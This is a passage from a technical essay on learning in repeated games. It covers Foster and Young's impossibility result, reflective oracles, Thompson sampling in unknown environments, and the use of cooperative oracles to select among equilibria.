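This is more than 1/2, so the strategies were not an equilibrium. If player 1 is more likely to play tails, she shows heads instead. He cannot deter her by threatening to punish her later, because she can guarantee herself 1/2 by tossing a coin, whatever he does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat of a grim trigger does deter defection.

Patience only affects how close to equilibrium the players must be before their odds are nearly even. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, each player gets at most 1/2 + ε, because the other gets at least 1/2 − ε. Player 2's deviation can be worth at most ε more than she already gets, so (1 − γ)*d* ≤ 2ε, or

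*d* ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.001, this limits *d* to 0.002 for players who care only about the current round, 0.02 for γ = 0.9 and 0.2 for γ = 0.99. Actual play can differ from the ε-Nash equilibrium by another ε. But the theorem holds for every ε, so the probabilities approach 1/2 for any fixed γ below 1.

### Foster and Young's objection

This conclusion is puzzling, because a player who maximises expected reward has a reason to randomise only when two actions tie exactly. If heads is even slightly better, he shows heads every time. Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that in almost all games close to matching pennies, such players do not reach equilibrium.

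In their version the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. Before the first round, each payoff in the table changes by a small random amount, drawn independently from a continuous density on the interval from −λ/2 to λ/2. Both players know the density, but each sees only his own payoffs. They then repeat the resulting game forever and see each other's actions.

The players maximise exactly, with any discount factors below 1, and may use any prior or learning rule. Their forecasts can depend on past actions but not on the payoffs drawn. This is reasonable because player 2's behaviour cannot depend on payoffs that only player 1 knows, and player 1 cannot use information he lacks about player 2's payoffs. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of his next-round forecasts tends to zero, so he may still make bad forecasts in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero.

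Foster and Young proved that if λ is small enough, then for almost all payoff draws, with probability 1, some player never learns to predict and the players' behavior does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. The result extends to every finite two-player zero-sum game whose equilibria all give every action positive probability.

For players who care only about the current round, the argument has four steps.

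1. Suppose both players forecast accurately. If player 1 were sure to show heads, player 2 would expect this and show tails. He would expect that in turn, and would prefer tails himself. The same happens if either player leans clearly towards one side, so both must randomise.
2. Player 1 randomises only if his forecast makes the two sides exactly equal. Suppose the draw raises his payoff for two heads from 1 to 1.03 and, for simplicity, changes nothing else. If he expects heads with probability *q*, heads is worth 1.03*q* − (1 − *q*) and tails is worth (1 − *q*) − *q*. These are equal only at *q* = 2/4.03, or about 0.4963.
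3. There are 4ᵗ possible histories of *t* rounds, and player 1 has one forecast after each. All his possible forecasts therefore form a countable list, which does not depend on the draw.
4. A draw from a continuous density has probability zero of producing a tie at any number on a countable list. With probability 1, player 1 is therefore never tied and never randomises, and in every round somebody's forecast is bad.

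Patient players complicate the argument because they could follow a predictable pattern without randomising, such as taking turns to win. Foster and Young rule this out by considering a long stretch of rounds in which both players forecast accurately. Each can secure roughly zero by tossing fair coins, and their payoffs sum to nearly zero, so neither can expect much more than zero. Taking turns fails because the player whose turn it is to lose would rather toss a coin. A patient player cannot accept losses now in return for wins later, since the impatient player would switch to fair coins when her turn to lose came. If player 1 strongly favoured one action, player 2 could exploit this once and toss fair coins afterwards, earning more than she expects. Both players must therefore randomise in every round of the stretch.

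Ties are also more complicated, because an action now affects later rounds. If player 1 randomises throughout a stretch of *m* rounds, he must be indifferent between showing heads in all of them and showing tails in all of them, provided he plays optimally afterwards. Let *w* be an amount added to both of his payoffs from heads. If *m* is large, increasing *w* raises the value of the all-heads plan more than that of the all-tails plan, because the extra payoff from heads during the stretch outweighs any effect on later rounds. The two plans can then tie for at most one value of *w*, which the random draw has probability zero of producing. Such a stretch could begin after only countably many histories, so the probability that any of them leads to a tie is still zero.

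For the same reason, play cannot converge to equilibrium. In every equilibrium of the perturbed game, both players choose each side with substantial probability in every round, so play close to equilibrium would also contain long stretches of randomisation.

An outside observer might not notice the failure. *Belief Learning* explains that when a player cares only about the current round, his private payoffs can fully determine his choices, even though those choices look random to anyone who does not know the payoffs. The observer may therefore see something like equilibrium play although neither player ever randomizes.

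### Why the ties can be exact

Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class of strategies is countable and that each strategy in it has positive prior weight, which rules out perturbing the payoffs by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value, because its completions affect ζ's exact forecasts.

For players who care only about the current round, the bound on prediction errors implies that ties must occur in nearly every round. Suppose player 1 is sure to show heads. If player 2 gave heads a probability of 1/2 or less, her forecast is off by at least 1/2. If she gave it more than 1/2, she is sure to show tails. Player 1 would have chosen tails if he had given heads a probability below 1/2, so his forecast is also off by at least 1/2 in this case. Either way, the round adds at least (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2 to the two players' combined squared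 error. The same is true of any round in which either player does not randomise.

For a strategy with prior weight *w*, the bound is ln(1/*w*). If both weights are one in a thousand, the combined total is at most about 13.8, so the expected number of rounds in which either player makes a definite choice is at most about 28. In all other rounds both players randomise, so both forecasts are exactly 1/2. Smaller weights raise the limit. For weights of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which might correspond to programs 1,000 bits long, it is about 2,800 rounds.

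The players' actual odds must also become nearly even. If player 2 forecasts heads with probability 1/2 but the oracle makes player 1 show heads with probability 0.6, player 2's squared error is 0.02. The bound limits how often this can happen.

If player 1 always breaks ties in favour of heads, he makes a definite choice in every round, so by the same calculation the combined error grows without limit. This would be impossible if each player's prior gave positive weight to the other's strategy, so at least one of the two strategies must lie outside the class.

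### Perturbed payoffs

The theorem still holds after any computable perturbation of the game, because the perturbed game is also computable. If Player 1 has the payoff of 1.03 from the earlier example, then by nearly the same calculation his forecast must be exactly 2/4.03 in all but a limited number of rounds.

One oracle and one prior ζ work for all computable payoffs, even though different payoffs require different forecasts. This is possible because different equilibrium odds eventually lead to different histories. Player 2 shows heads in about 50 per cent of rounds in the original game and about 49.6 per cent in the perturbed one, so ζ can forecast differently after each kind of history. Some forecasts will be wrong early on, when the histories still look alike, but the error bound allows for these errors.

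The two theorems are therefore compatible. Foster and Young's third step leaves only countably many forecasts at which ties can occur. Only countably many computable payoffs need such ties, so a continuous density gives the set of these payoffs probability zero. *Belief Learning* describes a similar division without an oracle. If the payoffs of matching pennies have positive probability and the players' best responses let them learn to predict each other, their odds of heads and tails become even, but exact maximisers cannot converge to the mixed equilibrium when the payoffs come from a continuous density.

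With an oracle chosen in advance, the exact result covers only countably many payoffs. If the oracle were chosen after the draw, it could be a reflective oracle that encodes all the digits of the payoffs drawn, and a player with this oracle could again compute a best response. But the forecasts would then depend on those payoffs, which Foster and Young rule out.

Excluding payoffs whose infinite string of digits no program can generate is fair in a theorem about players who are programs, since a program cannot contain such a string. But the exclusion is a weak answer to somebody who doubts that exact ties explain why real players randomise, because it removes unlimited precision from the payoffs while keeping it in the players' decisions, where the oracle compares two values with infinite precision.

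A better defence is that the excluded payoffs matter little if players tolerate small errors. Suppose each player rounds his payoffs to the nearest thousandth and best-responds to the rounded numbers. Rounding changes the value of any strategy by at most 0.0005. The rounded game is computable, so the theorem applies to it. An ε-Nash equilibrium of the rounded game is an (ε + 0.001)-Nash equilibrium of the original game. Finer rounding makes the extra error as small as the players like.

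Noguchi (2006), in *Bayesian Learning with Bounded Rationality*, also argues that Foster and Young's result depends on exact maximisation. His players receive a small imaginary bonus for randomising, so their choices change smoothly with the values of their actions. For example, the bonus might be one hundredth of the entropy of a player's choice, a measure of its randomness that is at most ln 2 for two actions. The bonus then never exceeds 0.007. In a single round, such a player shows heads with probability 0.5 if the sides tie, 0.73 if heads is better by 0.01, and 0.99995 if it is better by 0.1. The player can therefore randomise nearly evenly without an exact tie.

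Noguchi constructs priors under which such players almost surely approach an ε-Nash equilibrium without knowing one another's payoffs. The published version, *Bayesian Learning, Smooth Approximate Optimal Behavior, and Convergence to ε‐Nash Equilibrium* (Noguchi, 2015), proves that a single set of priors works for every finite game with slightly perturbed payoffs and every discount factor below 1. Unlike ζ, these priors depend on ε, so players may need to start with different priors to get closer to equilibrium.

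## What happens when the game is unknown?

A player who does not know the game has to learn its rules and payoffs as well as the other players' strategies. His hypotheses are now all environments in which a program with access to the oracle produces his observations and rewards in response to his actions. His subjective environment is one of them, so he has a grain of truth. But his forecasts become accurate only about what happens when he follows his own strategy. The value he expects from that strategy approaches its true value with probability 1, which Leike and colleagues call on-policy value convergence, though his estimates for other strategies can stay wrong forever.

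In a known repeated game, play approaches that of some Nash equilibrium despite such mistakes. But that guarantee requires the players to know their own payoffs, and in an unknown game they do not.

### Threats that nobody tests

Leike and colleagues use matching pennies to show how poorly players can do when they don't know the game. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and player 2 always shows heads. Neither knows that the game is matching pennies, or even that there is another player. Player 1 wins two rounds in three but could win every round by always showing heads. Player 2 could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. The values below assume a discount factor of 0.9 and depend on the point in the three-round cycle.

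| | Average reward | Value of the current strategy | Value of a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 2/3 | 0.63 to 0.70 | 1 |
| Player 2 | 1/3 | 0.30 to 0.37 | 1 |

Both players can nevertheless be Bayesians with a grain of truth who maximise expected reward. Each keeps to one strategy because his dogmatic prior makes him very sure that departing from it would be disastrous.

Building such a prior for player 2 starts with an ordinary prior over all environments in the class. Each environment has a twin that behaves identically as long as she shows heads, but gives her zero reward forever once she shows tails. The twins are also programs, so they already belong to the class. The new prior leaves 10 per cent of the total weight on the original prior and moves the other 90 per cent to the twins, each in proportion to its original's weight. While she shows heads, an environment and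 its twin make the same forecasts, so no observation can shift weight between them, and her forecasts are exactly as good as under the ordinary prior.

If she shows tails, the twins pay nothing and the original environments pay at most 1 per round, so the value she expects is at most

0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.1.

Once player 2's forecasts are accurate, showing heads is worth about a third to her, so she keeps showing heads. If her early forecasts put the value of heads at 0.1 or less, a share smaller than 10 per cent solves the problem. The same construction keeps player 1 repeating heads, heads, tails, and the players never come near an equilibrium.

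This could not happen if player 2 knew the game. She would know that choosing by a fair coin flip wins half the rounds on average against any opponent, so the threat of earning nothing forever would not be credible.

The construction also works in games other than matching pennies. Leike proves that for any computable deterministic strategy and any ε > 0, some prior over the whole class makes that strategy the only optimal one for as long as its expected value stays above ε. We can therefore choose any such strategy for each player and find priors that make all of them keep following their strategies, as long as each player's expected value stays above ε. For example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma could cooperate forever because each expects defection to lead to a bad outcome, even if neither would punish it. Leike concludes that without further assumptions about the priors, no meaningful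 convergence result is possible for Bayesian players in unknown games.

### Why a better prior is not enough

Orseau proved a theorem, which Leike retells, that every prior over all computable environments leads to too little exploration in some of them. The problem is therefore not limited to clearly bad priors, such as one that puts 90 per cent of its weight on imaginary punishments.

Suppose that a safe action pays 1/2 in every round. The alternative pays nothing for a long stretch, after which the player can return to the safe action. The stretch gets longer the later he starts it, so a detour begun in round *t* is worth at most 1/*t*. A Bayesian player must eventually stop taking this detour for good. His forecasts about his own strategy become accurate, so if he kept taking the detour, he would eventually expect almost nothing each time he started it. But his weight on the true environment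 never falls below its prior weight *w*, because that environment is deterministic and its predictions are always correct. He therefore values the safe action at no less than *w*/2, which would eventually be more than he expects from the detour.

A second environment is identical to the first until soon after the agent stops, when the detour begins to lead to a reward of 1 forever. The agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the two environments, so it stays with the safe action and falls short of the best strategy by 1/2 in every later round. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

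### Asymptotic optimality

The convergence theorem for unknown games therefore concerns players who explore more than a Bayesian would. It requires their strategies to be asymptotically optimal in mean. Let V\* be the highest value that any strategy could achieve in the true environment after the player's history so far, and let V be the value of continuing with his own strategy. His strategy is asymptotically optimal in mean if

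E[V\* − V] → 0

in every environment in the class. Both values look forward from wherever the player now stands, so the definition does not count rewards that he has already lost.

Such a player can never stop exploring, since a new opportunity might open up after he stops. He also has to explore for long stretches at a time, because some opportunities pay only after many rounds of effort. How long depends on his effective horizon, the number of rounds after which only a fraction ε of the total discount weight remains. With geometric discounting this is

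H(ε) = log ε / log γ, rounded up.

For γ = 0.9, the horizon is 22 rounds at a tolerance of 0.1, 44 at 0.01, and 66 at 0.001.

### Thompson sampling

In 1933, Thompson proposed a simple way to explore when choosing between treatments or slot machines with unknown odds. Leike adapts it to general environments as follows.

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities given by the current posterior.
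2. Follow a strategy that is optimal in that environment for H(ε) rounds.
3. Update the posterior, reduce ε slightly and start again. Over time, ε tends to zero.

A dogmatic prior does not hold such a player back for long. Suppose player 1 keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and player 2 gives the real environment a weight of 0.1 and its punishing twin a weight of 0.9. As long as she draws the twin, she shows heads and learns nothing. But each draw has a 10 per cent chance of picking the real environment, and then she shows tails within two rounds and wins. That win is impossible in the twin, so she rules the twin out. The chance that she draws the twin 50 times in a row is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent.

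Exploration is far more efficient when the player commits to each draw for a stretch of rounds. Suppose a hypothesis with weight 0.1 predicts a reward only after 20 rounds of the same unusual action. A player who commits tests it on one draw in ten. If he drew again every round and learned nothing in between, he would take that action 20 times in a row with probability 10⁻²⁰.

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments. Informally, an environment that predicts too much reward loses weight when the player acts on it and earns less than predicted. One that predicts too little may keep its weight as long as he acts on it. But the weight of the true environment does not shrink to zero, so he keeps sampling it and then earns more than the pessimistic environment predicted.

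When rewards are random, a disappointing result may just be bad luck, so Leike's full proof uses a different argument. Because of merging, nearly all the posterior weight ends up on environments that give nearly the same forecasts of what the player's own behaviour will lead to. That behaviour is a random mixture that includes the optimal strategy of every environment that keeps substantial weight. These environments must therefore also nearly agree on what each of those strategies would achieve.

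Let μ be the true environment, ρ the one he draws, and μ\* and ρ\* the strategies that are optimal in each. Write V_μ(ρ\*) for the value of ρ\* in μ. For any small β, with a probability that approaches 1,

V_μ(μ\*) ≤ V_ρ(μ\*) + 3β ≤ V_ρ(ρ\*) + 3β ≤ V_μ(ρ\*) + 6β.

The first and last steps hold because each strategy has nearly the same value in both environments, and the middle step holds because ρ\* is optimal in ρ. The strategy he follows is therefore within 6β of the best one in the true environment.

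A Thompson sampler can still make mistakes infinitely often, though they become ever less likely in any given round. Leike gives an example in which the sampler sets out infinitely often on a path that leads nowhere, and each time it would do better to turn back after the first step. For γ = 0.9, the value of its strategy at that point is at least 0.045 below the best possible.

### Convergence to equilibrium

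Suppose all players in a computable game use Thompson sampling over the class of environments and share one reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues proved that for every ε > 0, the probability that a given player's strategy is an ε-best response tends to 1 over time.

1. A program with access to the oracle can carry out Thompson sampling. Wyeth and colleagues show that it need not even remember its last draw. It can average over the environments it might have drawn at the start of the current stretch, giving more weight to those that fit its actions since then.
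2. Another program can produce player *i*'s subjective environment, which therefore belongs to the class he considers.
3. His strategy is asymptotically optimal in every environment in the class, so his expected shortfall in this one tends to zero.
4. A shortfall is never negative, so the probability that it reaches ε is at most its expected value divided by ε. This also tends to zero.

For example, if each of two players has an expected shortfall of 0.0001, each is within 0.01 of a best response with probability at least 99 per cent. The probability that both are within 0.01 is at least 98 per cent, and when they are, their strategies form a 0.01-Nash equilibrium. For any finite number of players, the probability of an ε-Nash equilibrium tends to 1 as the expected shortfalls tend to 0.

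The theorem covers many more games than the theorem for Bayesian players who know the game. The game need not repeat a single round, and the players need not see one another's actions. They also need not believe that their opponents act independently, since the class contains environments in which the opponents collude. Each player can use any asymptotically optimal strategy that a program with the oracle can carry out, not just Thompson sampling, and the players can have different discount factors.

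In matching pennies, two Thompson samplers eventually choose heads and tails with almost equal probability most of the time, for the same reason that Bayesian players who know the game do.

The theorem applies only to histories that the players reach. Leike and colleagues point out that Thompson samplers generally do not learn to respond well to situations that never arise, so their equilibrium need not be subgame perfect. They consider this unavoidable, because no player can learn about parts of an unknown game that it never encounters.

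### Weights that a player can draw from

Thompson sampling requires more of the prior than Bayesian play does. The simplicity-based weights used in Solomonoff induction and AIXI add up to less than 1. Leike and colleagues remarked that this makes no difference, which is true of the mixture because the oracle can complete its forecasts. But a Thompson sampler has to draw a single environment. Some draws never produce one, and the algorithm does not specify what the player should do then.

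Wyeth and colleagues tried to repair this with the oracle but found no way to do so. Completing the mixture yields good forecasts but no explicit weights to draw from. Completing each weight separately might produce weights that do not sum to 1. Dividing every weight by the total also fails, because the estimated quotients can decrease, as the mixture's forecasts can.

The weights must therefore add up to exactly 1, and a program must be able to calculate them to any chosen precision. For example, the *k*-th program on the list can have weight 2⁻ᵏ. The drawback is that the prior no longer follows the standard measure of simplicity. With suitable weights and a suitable oracle, the resulting strategies are limit-computable.

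### The price of exploration

The theorem doesn't specify how long convergence takes. An asymptotically optimal agent can behave in any way for the first million rounds, and Leike thinks a concrete rate is probably impossible for such a large class of environments.

One of his examples shows how much reward the search can sacrifice. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.95 every round, and exactly one of 1,000 others pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. A Bayesian who considers the 1,000 machines equally likely to be the good one plays the 0.95 machine forever. A Thompson sampler tries, on average, about 500 machines that pay nothing before it finds the good one. If it plays each for 44 rounds, it goes about 22,000 rounds without reward to gain 0.05 per round afterwards.

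Exploration can also do permanent damage. Suppose that player 2 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma uses a grim trigger. Player 1 gives this strategy a weight of 0.9, and gives the remaining 0.1 to the possibility that she cooperates whatever he does. The two hypotheses make the same forecasts until he defects, so the weights stay where they are. With a discount factor of 0.9, and again leaving out the scaling factor, permanent cooperation is worth 30. Defecting is worth 13 against a grim trigger and 40 against an unconditional cooperator, which gives an average of

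0.9 · 13 + 0.1 · 40 = 15.7.

A Bayesian with these beliefs cooperates forever. But on every draw, a Thompson sampler has a 10 per cent chance of acting as though player 2 would forgive anything, so he eventually defects. After that, player 2 defects in every round and he can get only 10.

Other asymptotically optimal strategies do no better here. A player who might cooperate forever would fall permanently short of the best response to an unconditional cooperator, so he has to defect to find out which opponent he faces. Once he has provoked the grim trigger, constant defection is his best response, and he meets the theorem's standard. More generally, Leike states that an agent in an environment with traps either falls into one or fails to be asymptotically optimal, because it can't rule out that a trap hides a large reward without trying it.

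The danger disappears if a player can always recover from mistakes. Leike proves that if past mistakes reduce the value still available by less and less over time, an asymptotically optimal player's average loss per round tends to zero, under mild conditions on the discounting. But with geometric discounting the player's horizon never grows, so the environment would have to allow ever faster recovery. Many ordinary opponents do not meet this condition, and a grim trigger allows no recovery.

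## Which equilibrium is played, and who chooses it?

The convergence theorems imply that play approaches some Nash equilibrium. Repeated matching pennies has only one, but many games have several, and some equilibria are much better for the players than others. Which one the players reach depends partly on their priors and partly on the oracle. The oracle's effect is easiest to see in a one-round game.

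### One game, three oracles

Suppose both players earn 1 if both show heads, 1/2 if both show tails, and nothing if the sides differ.

| Coordination game | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Tails** | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Both players showing heads is an equilibrium, and so is both showing tails. In a third equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/3. Each player's expected payoff is then 1/3 from heads and 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3 from tails.

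Let each player choose by the method of Fallenstein and colleagues, asking the oracle about a program that compares his two actions. If player 2 shows heads with probability *q*, player 1's comparison program outputs 1 with probability

(*q* − (1 − *q*)/2 + 1)/2 = (1 + 3*q*)/4.

This is above 1/2 when *q* is above 1/3. The oracle must then answer yes, and player 1 shows heads. Player 2's program works the same way, which leaves three consistent sets of answers.

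| Oracle's answer to both players | Probability of heads | Value to each player |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 1 | 1 |
| Always no | 0 | 1/2 |
| Yes with probability 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in one-shot games generally, the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their comparison queries as a reflective oracle must. If the payoffs are rational numbers, every equilibrium of the game comes from some reflective oracle. One can find such an oracle by setting the answers to the players' queries so that they produce the equilibrium, then using the existence proof to supply the answers to all other queries.

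The same method shows that there are uncountably many reflective oracles. Wyeth and colleagues show that if the programs in a group never query the oracle about any program outside the group, any consistent set of answers about the group extends to a full reflective oracle. The two players and their comparison programs form such a group. Adding an idle instruction to each program gives a second pair of players in the same game, and the oracle's answers can lead the first pair to play heads and the second to play tails, so the payoffs alone do not determine what happens. There are uncountably many oracles because there are infinitely many such pairs and the answers for each can be chosen independently.

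Two oracles that give different answers have no natural compromise. For example, averaging the first two rows of the table gives an oracle that answers yes half the time. Each player would then show heads with probability 1/2, which is above 1/3, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* uses gaps like this between oracles to show that, in general, no rule can assign oracles to programs so that small changes in the programs' numerical parameters cause only small changes in the oracle.

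### When the players use different oracles

Suppose player 1 consults an oracle that always answers yes in this game, and player 2 consults one that always answers no. He shows heads, she shows tails, and both earn nothing. He could have earned 1/2 by matching her tails, or she could have earned 1 by matching his heads. Each oracle is reflective, and its answers would have been correct if both players had used it.

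The players' choices are no longer guaranteed to be best responses to each other. Each player still responds optimally to a forecast of the other, but that forecast is based on a different oracle from the one the other player consults. A single reflective oracle could not have produced heads against tails, since that is not an equilibrium.

In a one-shot game, the oracles only have to agree on the players' own queries. In a single round of matching pennies they always do, because every reflective oracle must answer those queries yes or no with equal probability.

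Repetition helps only if each player can learn what the other does. If player 2 uses an ordinary computable strategy, player 1 will learn to predict her, because the class that his oracle defines contains every such strategy. But any strategy is computable with some reflective oracle, so player 2's oracle may let her compute a strategy outside his class, such as always showing the side to which his mixture ζ assigns the lower probability. His prior then has no grain of truth, and the theorem for Bayesian players no longer applies.

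### Repetition adds more equilibria

Even with a shared oracle, the theorems constrain behaviour much less in some repeated games than in others, because of the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough, every combination of average payoffs that they can reach together and that gives each of them more than his minmax payoff is the result of some Nash equilibrium. The players follow a plan that produces those payoffs, and if someone departs from it, the others punish him by holding him to his minmax payoff.

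In the prisoner's dilemma the minmax payoff is 1. Suppose both players cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates. If anyone departs from this plan, both defect forever. Player 2 earns 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on. With γ = 0.9 and no scaling, this is worth 3/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.8, at the start, while defecting immediately is worth 4 + 9 = 13. In an even round, keeping to the plan is worth about 14.2 to her and defecting is worth 10. She therefore accepts the plan, even though player 1 gets about 34.7.

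| Equilibrium | Player 1's total | Player 2's total |
|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 10 | 10 |
| Player 1 exploits every second round | 34.7 | 15.8 |
| Two grim triggers | 30 | 30 |

If the players know each other's programs, the oracle alone determines which of these equilibria is played. Each program only compares its player's actions and takes the better one. With one oracle the programs behave like grim triggers, and with another they always defect. Neither program contains an instruction to retaliate, so the threat of retaliation exists only in the oracle's answers about what the programs would do after a defection.

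### What the priors decide

When players start with a prior over strategies, the oracle has less influence over which equilibrium they play. For example, in the class of grim triggers, suppose each player gives probability *u* to the ordinary grim trigger and 1 − *u* to "always defect". Starting with cooperation is worth 30*u* + 9(1 − *u*), and defecting is worth 13*u* + 10(1 − *u*). Cooperation is better when *u* is above 1/18, or about 5.6 per cent.

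If both players start with *u* = 0.06, they cooperate forever and earn 30 each. If both start with 0.05, they defect forever and earn 10 each. In both cases, the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, and the players respond optimally to them and never find a reason to regret their priors. If one player starts with 0.06 and the other is slightly more pessimistic, at 0.05, the first cooperates once, earns nothing in that round, and then both defect.

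With a prior over all programs that can use the oracle, the prior and the oracle both influence which equilibrium is played, but the oracle determines the outcome only when the prior puts the players' forecasts close to the point where their preferred action changes. In the coordination game, suppose the players care only about the current round. Player 1 gives player 2's actual program a weight of 0.01, and the other programs on his list contribute 0.33 to his forecast of heads whatever the oracle does. If the oracle makes her show heads with probability *a*, his forecast is 0.33 + 0.01*a*, and he prefers heads if this is above 1/3. Suppose she has the same beliefs about him. The oracle can then make both show heads, since 0.34 is above 1/3, or both show tails, since 0.33 is below it. If the other programs contributed 0.5 instead, both players would show heads under every reflective oracle.

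### An assumption in place of an explanation?

All the results about several players assume that the players share one oracle. One objection is that this oracle settles the choice of equilibrium in advance, for every possible game at once, rather than solving the selection problem. Real players have to arrive at a convention by bargaining, precedent or trial and error, any of which can fail, and the theory does not model that process.

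Replacing the oracle with an approximation that a real machine could run would probably not remove the difficulty. There would most likely be many such approximations, and players who used different ones would have no guarantee of how well they would do together. The difficulty would be much smaller if there were a natural family of oracles such that anything computable with one member was at least approximately computable with every other. Nobody has found such a family. It could not include all reflective oracles, because a strategy computable with one may not be even approximately computable with another.

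The objection seems right for one-shot games. Two players who consult the same oracle coordinate because the oracle has already coordinated them, much as two players who are certain of the same equilibrium have nothing to learn. The objection is only partly right for repeated games, where the players do not know each other's strategies and may hold different priors, so they still have something to learn. The shared oracle gives them a common list of possible strategies, which is less than agreement on an equilibrium but still needs to be explained.

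Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and write that it is hard to see how to justify it. They suggest three settings in which it might be reasonable.

The first is a single agent that predicts both itself and its environment. Such an agent can sensibly use one oracle for both predictions, and Wyeth and colleagues expect convergence even if the environment uses no oracle, as long as the environment is in the agent's class. This is convincing, but it avoids the difficulty because there is no second player.

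Members of a common culture might also share something like an oracle. People who grow up together often agree on what to do in a coordination game, and in a one-shot game they need to agree only about that game. But cultural conventions cover familiar situations, while a reflective oracle gives consistent answers about every program. The conventions also have a history, which a theory of equilibrium selection would have to describe.

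The last suggestion concerns parts of one mind. Wyeth and colleagues describe both this suggestion and the previous one as speculative. The assumption could be literally true here, because several parts can consult the same component. Something similar might hold for AI systems built from one base model, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions as a source of similarity between agents. The assumption is thus most credible for players with a common origin and least credible for strangers, the original subject of the grain of truth problem.

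### Choosing a good equilibrium

If the oracle determines which equilibrium is played, we might want one that leads to a Pareto optimal outcome, meaning that no other available outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. In the coordination game, an oracle that leads both players to choose heads meets this standard, but one that leads both to choose tails does not.

An early proposal, *reflective oracles and superationality*, changes the players but not the oracle. Each player asks the oracle how likely both players are to take each action. If a small shift by both would benefit both, each player makes their part of the shift with a small probability. An outcome is stable only if no such shift from it exists. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two of these players end up close to a Pareto optimum.

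However, the method can get stuck in other games. In a stag hunt, hunting stag gives a payoff of 4 if both players do it and 0 if only one does, while hunting hare always gives 3. If both hunt hare, a small shift towards stag makes both worse off. Such a shift raises their payoffs only when each already hunts stag with probability above 3/8, so the players can remain at 3 each. The method has another weakness in the prisoner's dilemma. A player using it has to cooperate with someone who always defects, because any other outcome leaves room for a joint improvement. A revised version avoids this by switching to its minmax strategy when its payoff would drop below the minmax value.

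Scott Garrabrant's *cooperative oracles introduction* (2017) instead proposes selecting among the oracles, an idea it presents as joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle whose choice among consistent answers is, roughly, Pareto optimal for the programs involved. Its answers must still be correct about what the programs do, so two best responders in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma defect under every reflective oracle. If each player instead cooperates with the same probability as the other, any shared probability *p* is consistent and gives each player an expected payoff of 1 + 2*p*, so a cooperative oracle selects *p* = 1.

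*Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* proves the basic result that, with finitely many players, some outcome acceptable to all of them is Pareto optimal among such outcomes. Each player has a rule that specifies which of their own choices are acceptable, given everyone else's. The rules must meet the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, which makes the set of outcomes acceptable to everyone nonempty and compact. The proof takes the outcomes in this set that are best for player 1, then the ones among those that are best for player 2, and so on. Any outcome left at the end is Pareto optimal within the set.

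In one of the post's examples, greed leaves both players worse off. A player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other 2, so each gains 1 if both cooperate fully. Each player thinks he deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. For every unit by which he falls short of 1.1, he insists that the other fall short of 0.8 by at least a tenth of a unit. The best outcome that meets both players' demands gives each about 0.77.

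Extending this to all programs at once is harder. Every program has a counterpart with exactly the opposite goal, so any change that helps one hurts the other, and every outcome is Pareto optimal. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore ignore the preferences of players whom the programs involved never query. For example, if two prisoners' programs never query a third player who wants them to defect, his preference does not affect which outcome is chosen for them. *Cooperative Oracles: Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima* proves that an optimum in this sense always exists for finitely many players. The proof starts with the groups that depend on nobody else, fixes their choices, and then moves on to the players who depend on them.

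With infinitely many players, such an optimum may not exist. The post describes an endless chain of players who each want to output 1 as often as possible. Each player outputs 1 half as often as the player before him, but if that player never outputs 1, he can choose freely how often to do so. Whichever player is the first to output 1, some earlier player would gain by starting instead. The post proves only that there is always an "almost" optimal outcome, which roughly means an outcome arbitrarily close to optimal ones for each player. In the chain, the outcome in which nobody ever outputs 1 is almost optimal in this sense, even though many outcomes improve on it.

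The rule about bystanders can also fail because of a tiny payoff. A reader of the post imagined that the third party must give one of the prisoners a bonus of 10⁻¹⁰ and can choose which one. The prisoners then depend on him, so his opposition counts in full and the rule no longer selects cooperation. The reply accepted the objection and left a better measure of dependence to future work.

*strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* (2018) reports that the existence proof for outcomes also works for oracles. Constructing an oracle for a particular outcome is harder, because the known proof requires each player's choice to change continuously with the others' probabilities. A best responder violates this condition, since in matching pennies he switches between heads and tails when his forecast crosses 1/2. For best responders in a single finite game, though, the theorem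 of Fallenstein and colleagues already provides an oracle for every equilibrium, including the best one, so the obstacle concerns players who follow other rules.

*Distributed Cooperation* looks for a procedure that could find a good outcome in a finite game. It divides the possible outcomes into small cells, and the players rule out cells, starting with those they like least, until one remains. The post proves that the process can always continue and that the last cell is Pareto optimal if each cell is judged by its midpoint. But a commenter noticed that judging cells by their midpoints can give the wrong result. A cell whose midpoint gives three players 2, 2 and 3 may survive over one whose midpoint gives them 100, 100 and 2.9999999, because the third player would get slightly less from the second. Yet a point near the second midpoint might give them 100, 100 and 3, which is better for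 two players and no worse for the third. Using smaller cells is not guaranteed to remove such errors. Garrabrant later wrote that he did not intend to return to the subject.

Even if cooperative oracles were perfected, players would still need to share the same one. Suppose that matching on heads pays player 1 twice as much as player 2, and matching on tails does the reverse. Both outcomes are Pareto optimal, so one cooperative oracle can select heads and another tails. Two players who use different cooperative oracles can therefore show different sides and earn nothing.

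## Can the solution be computed?

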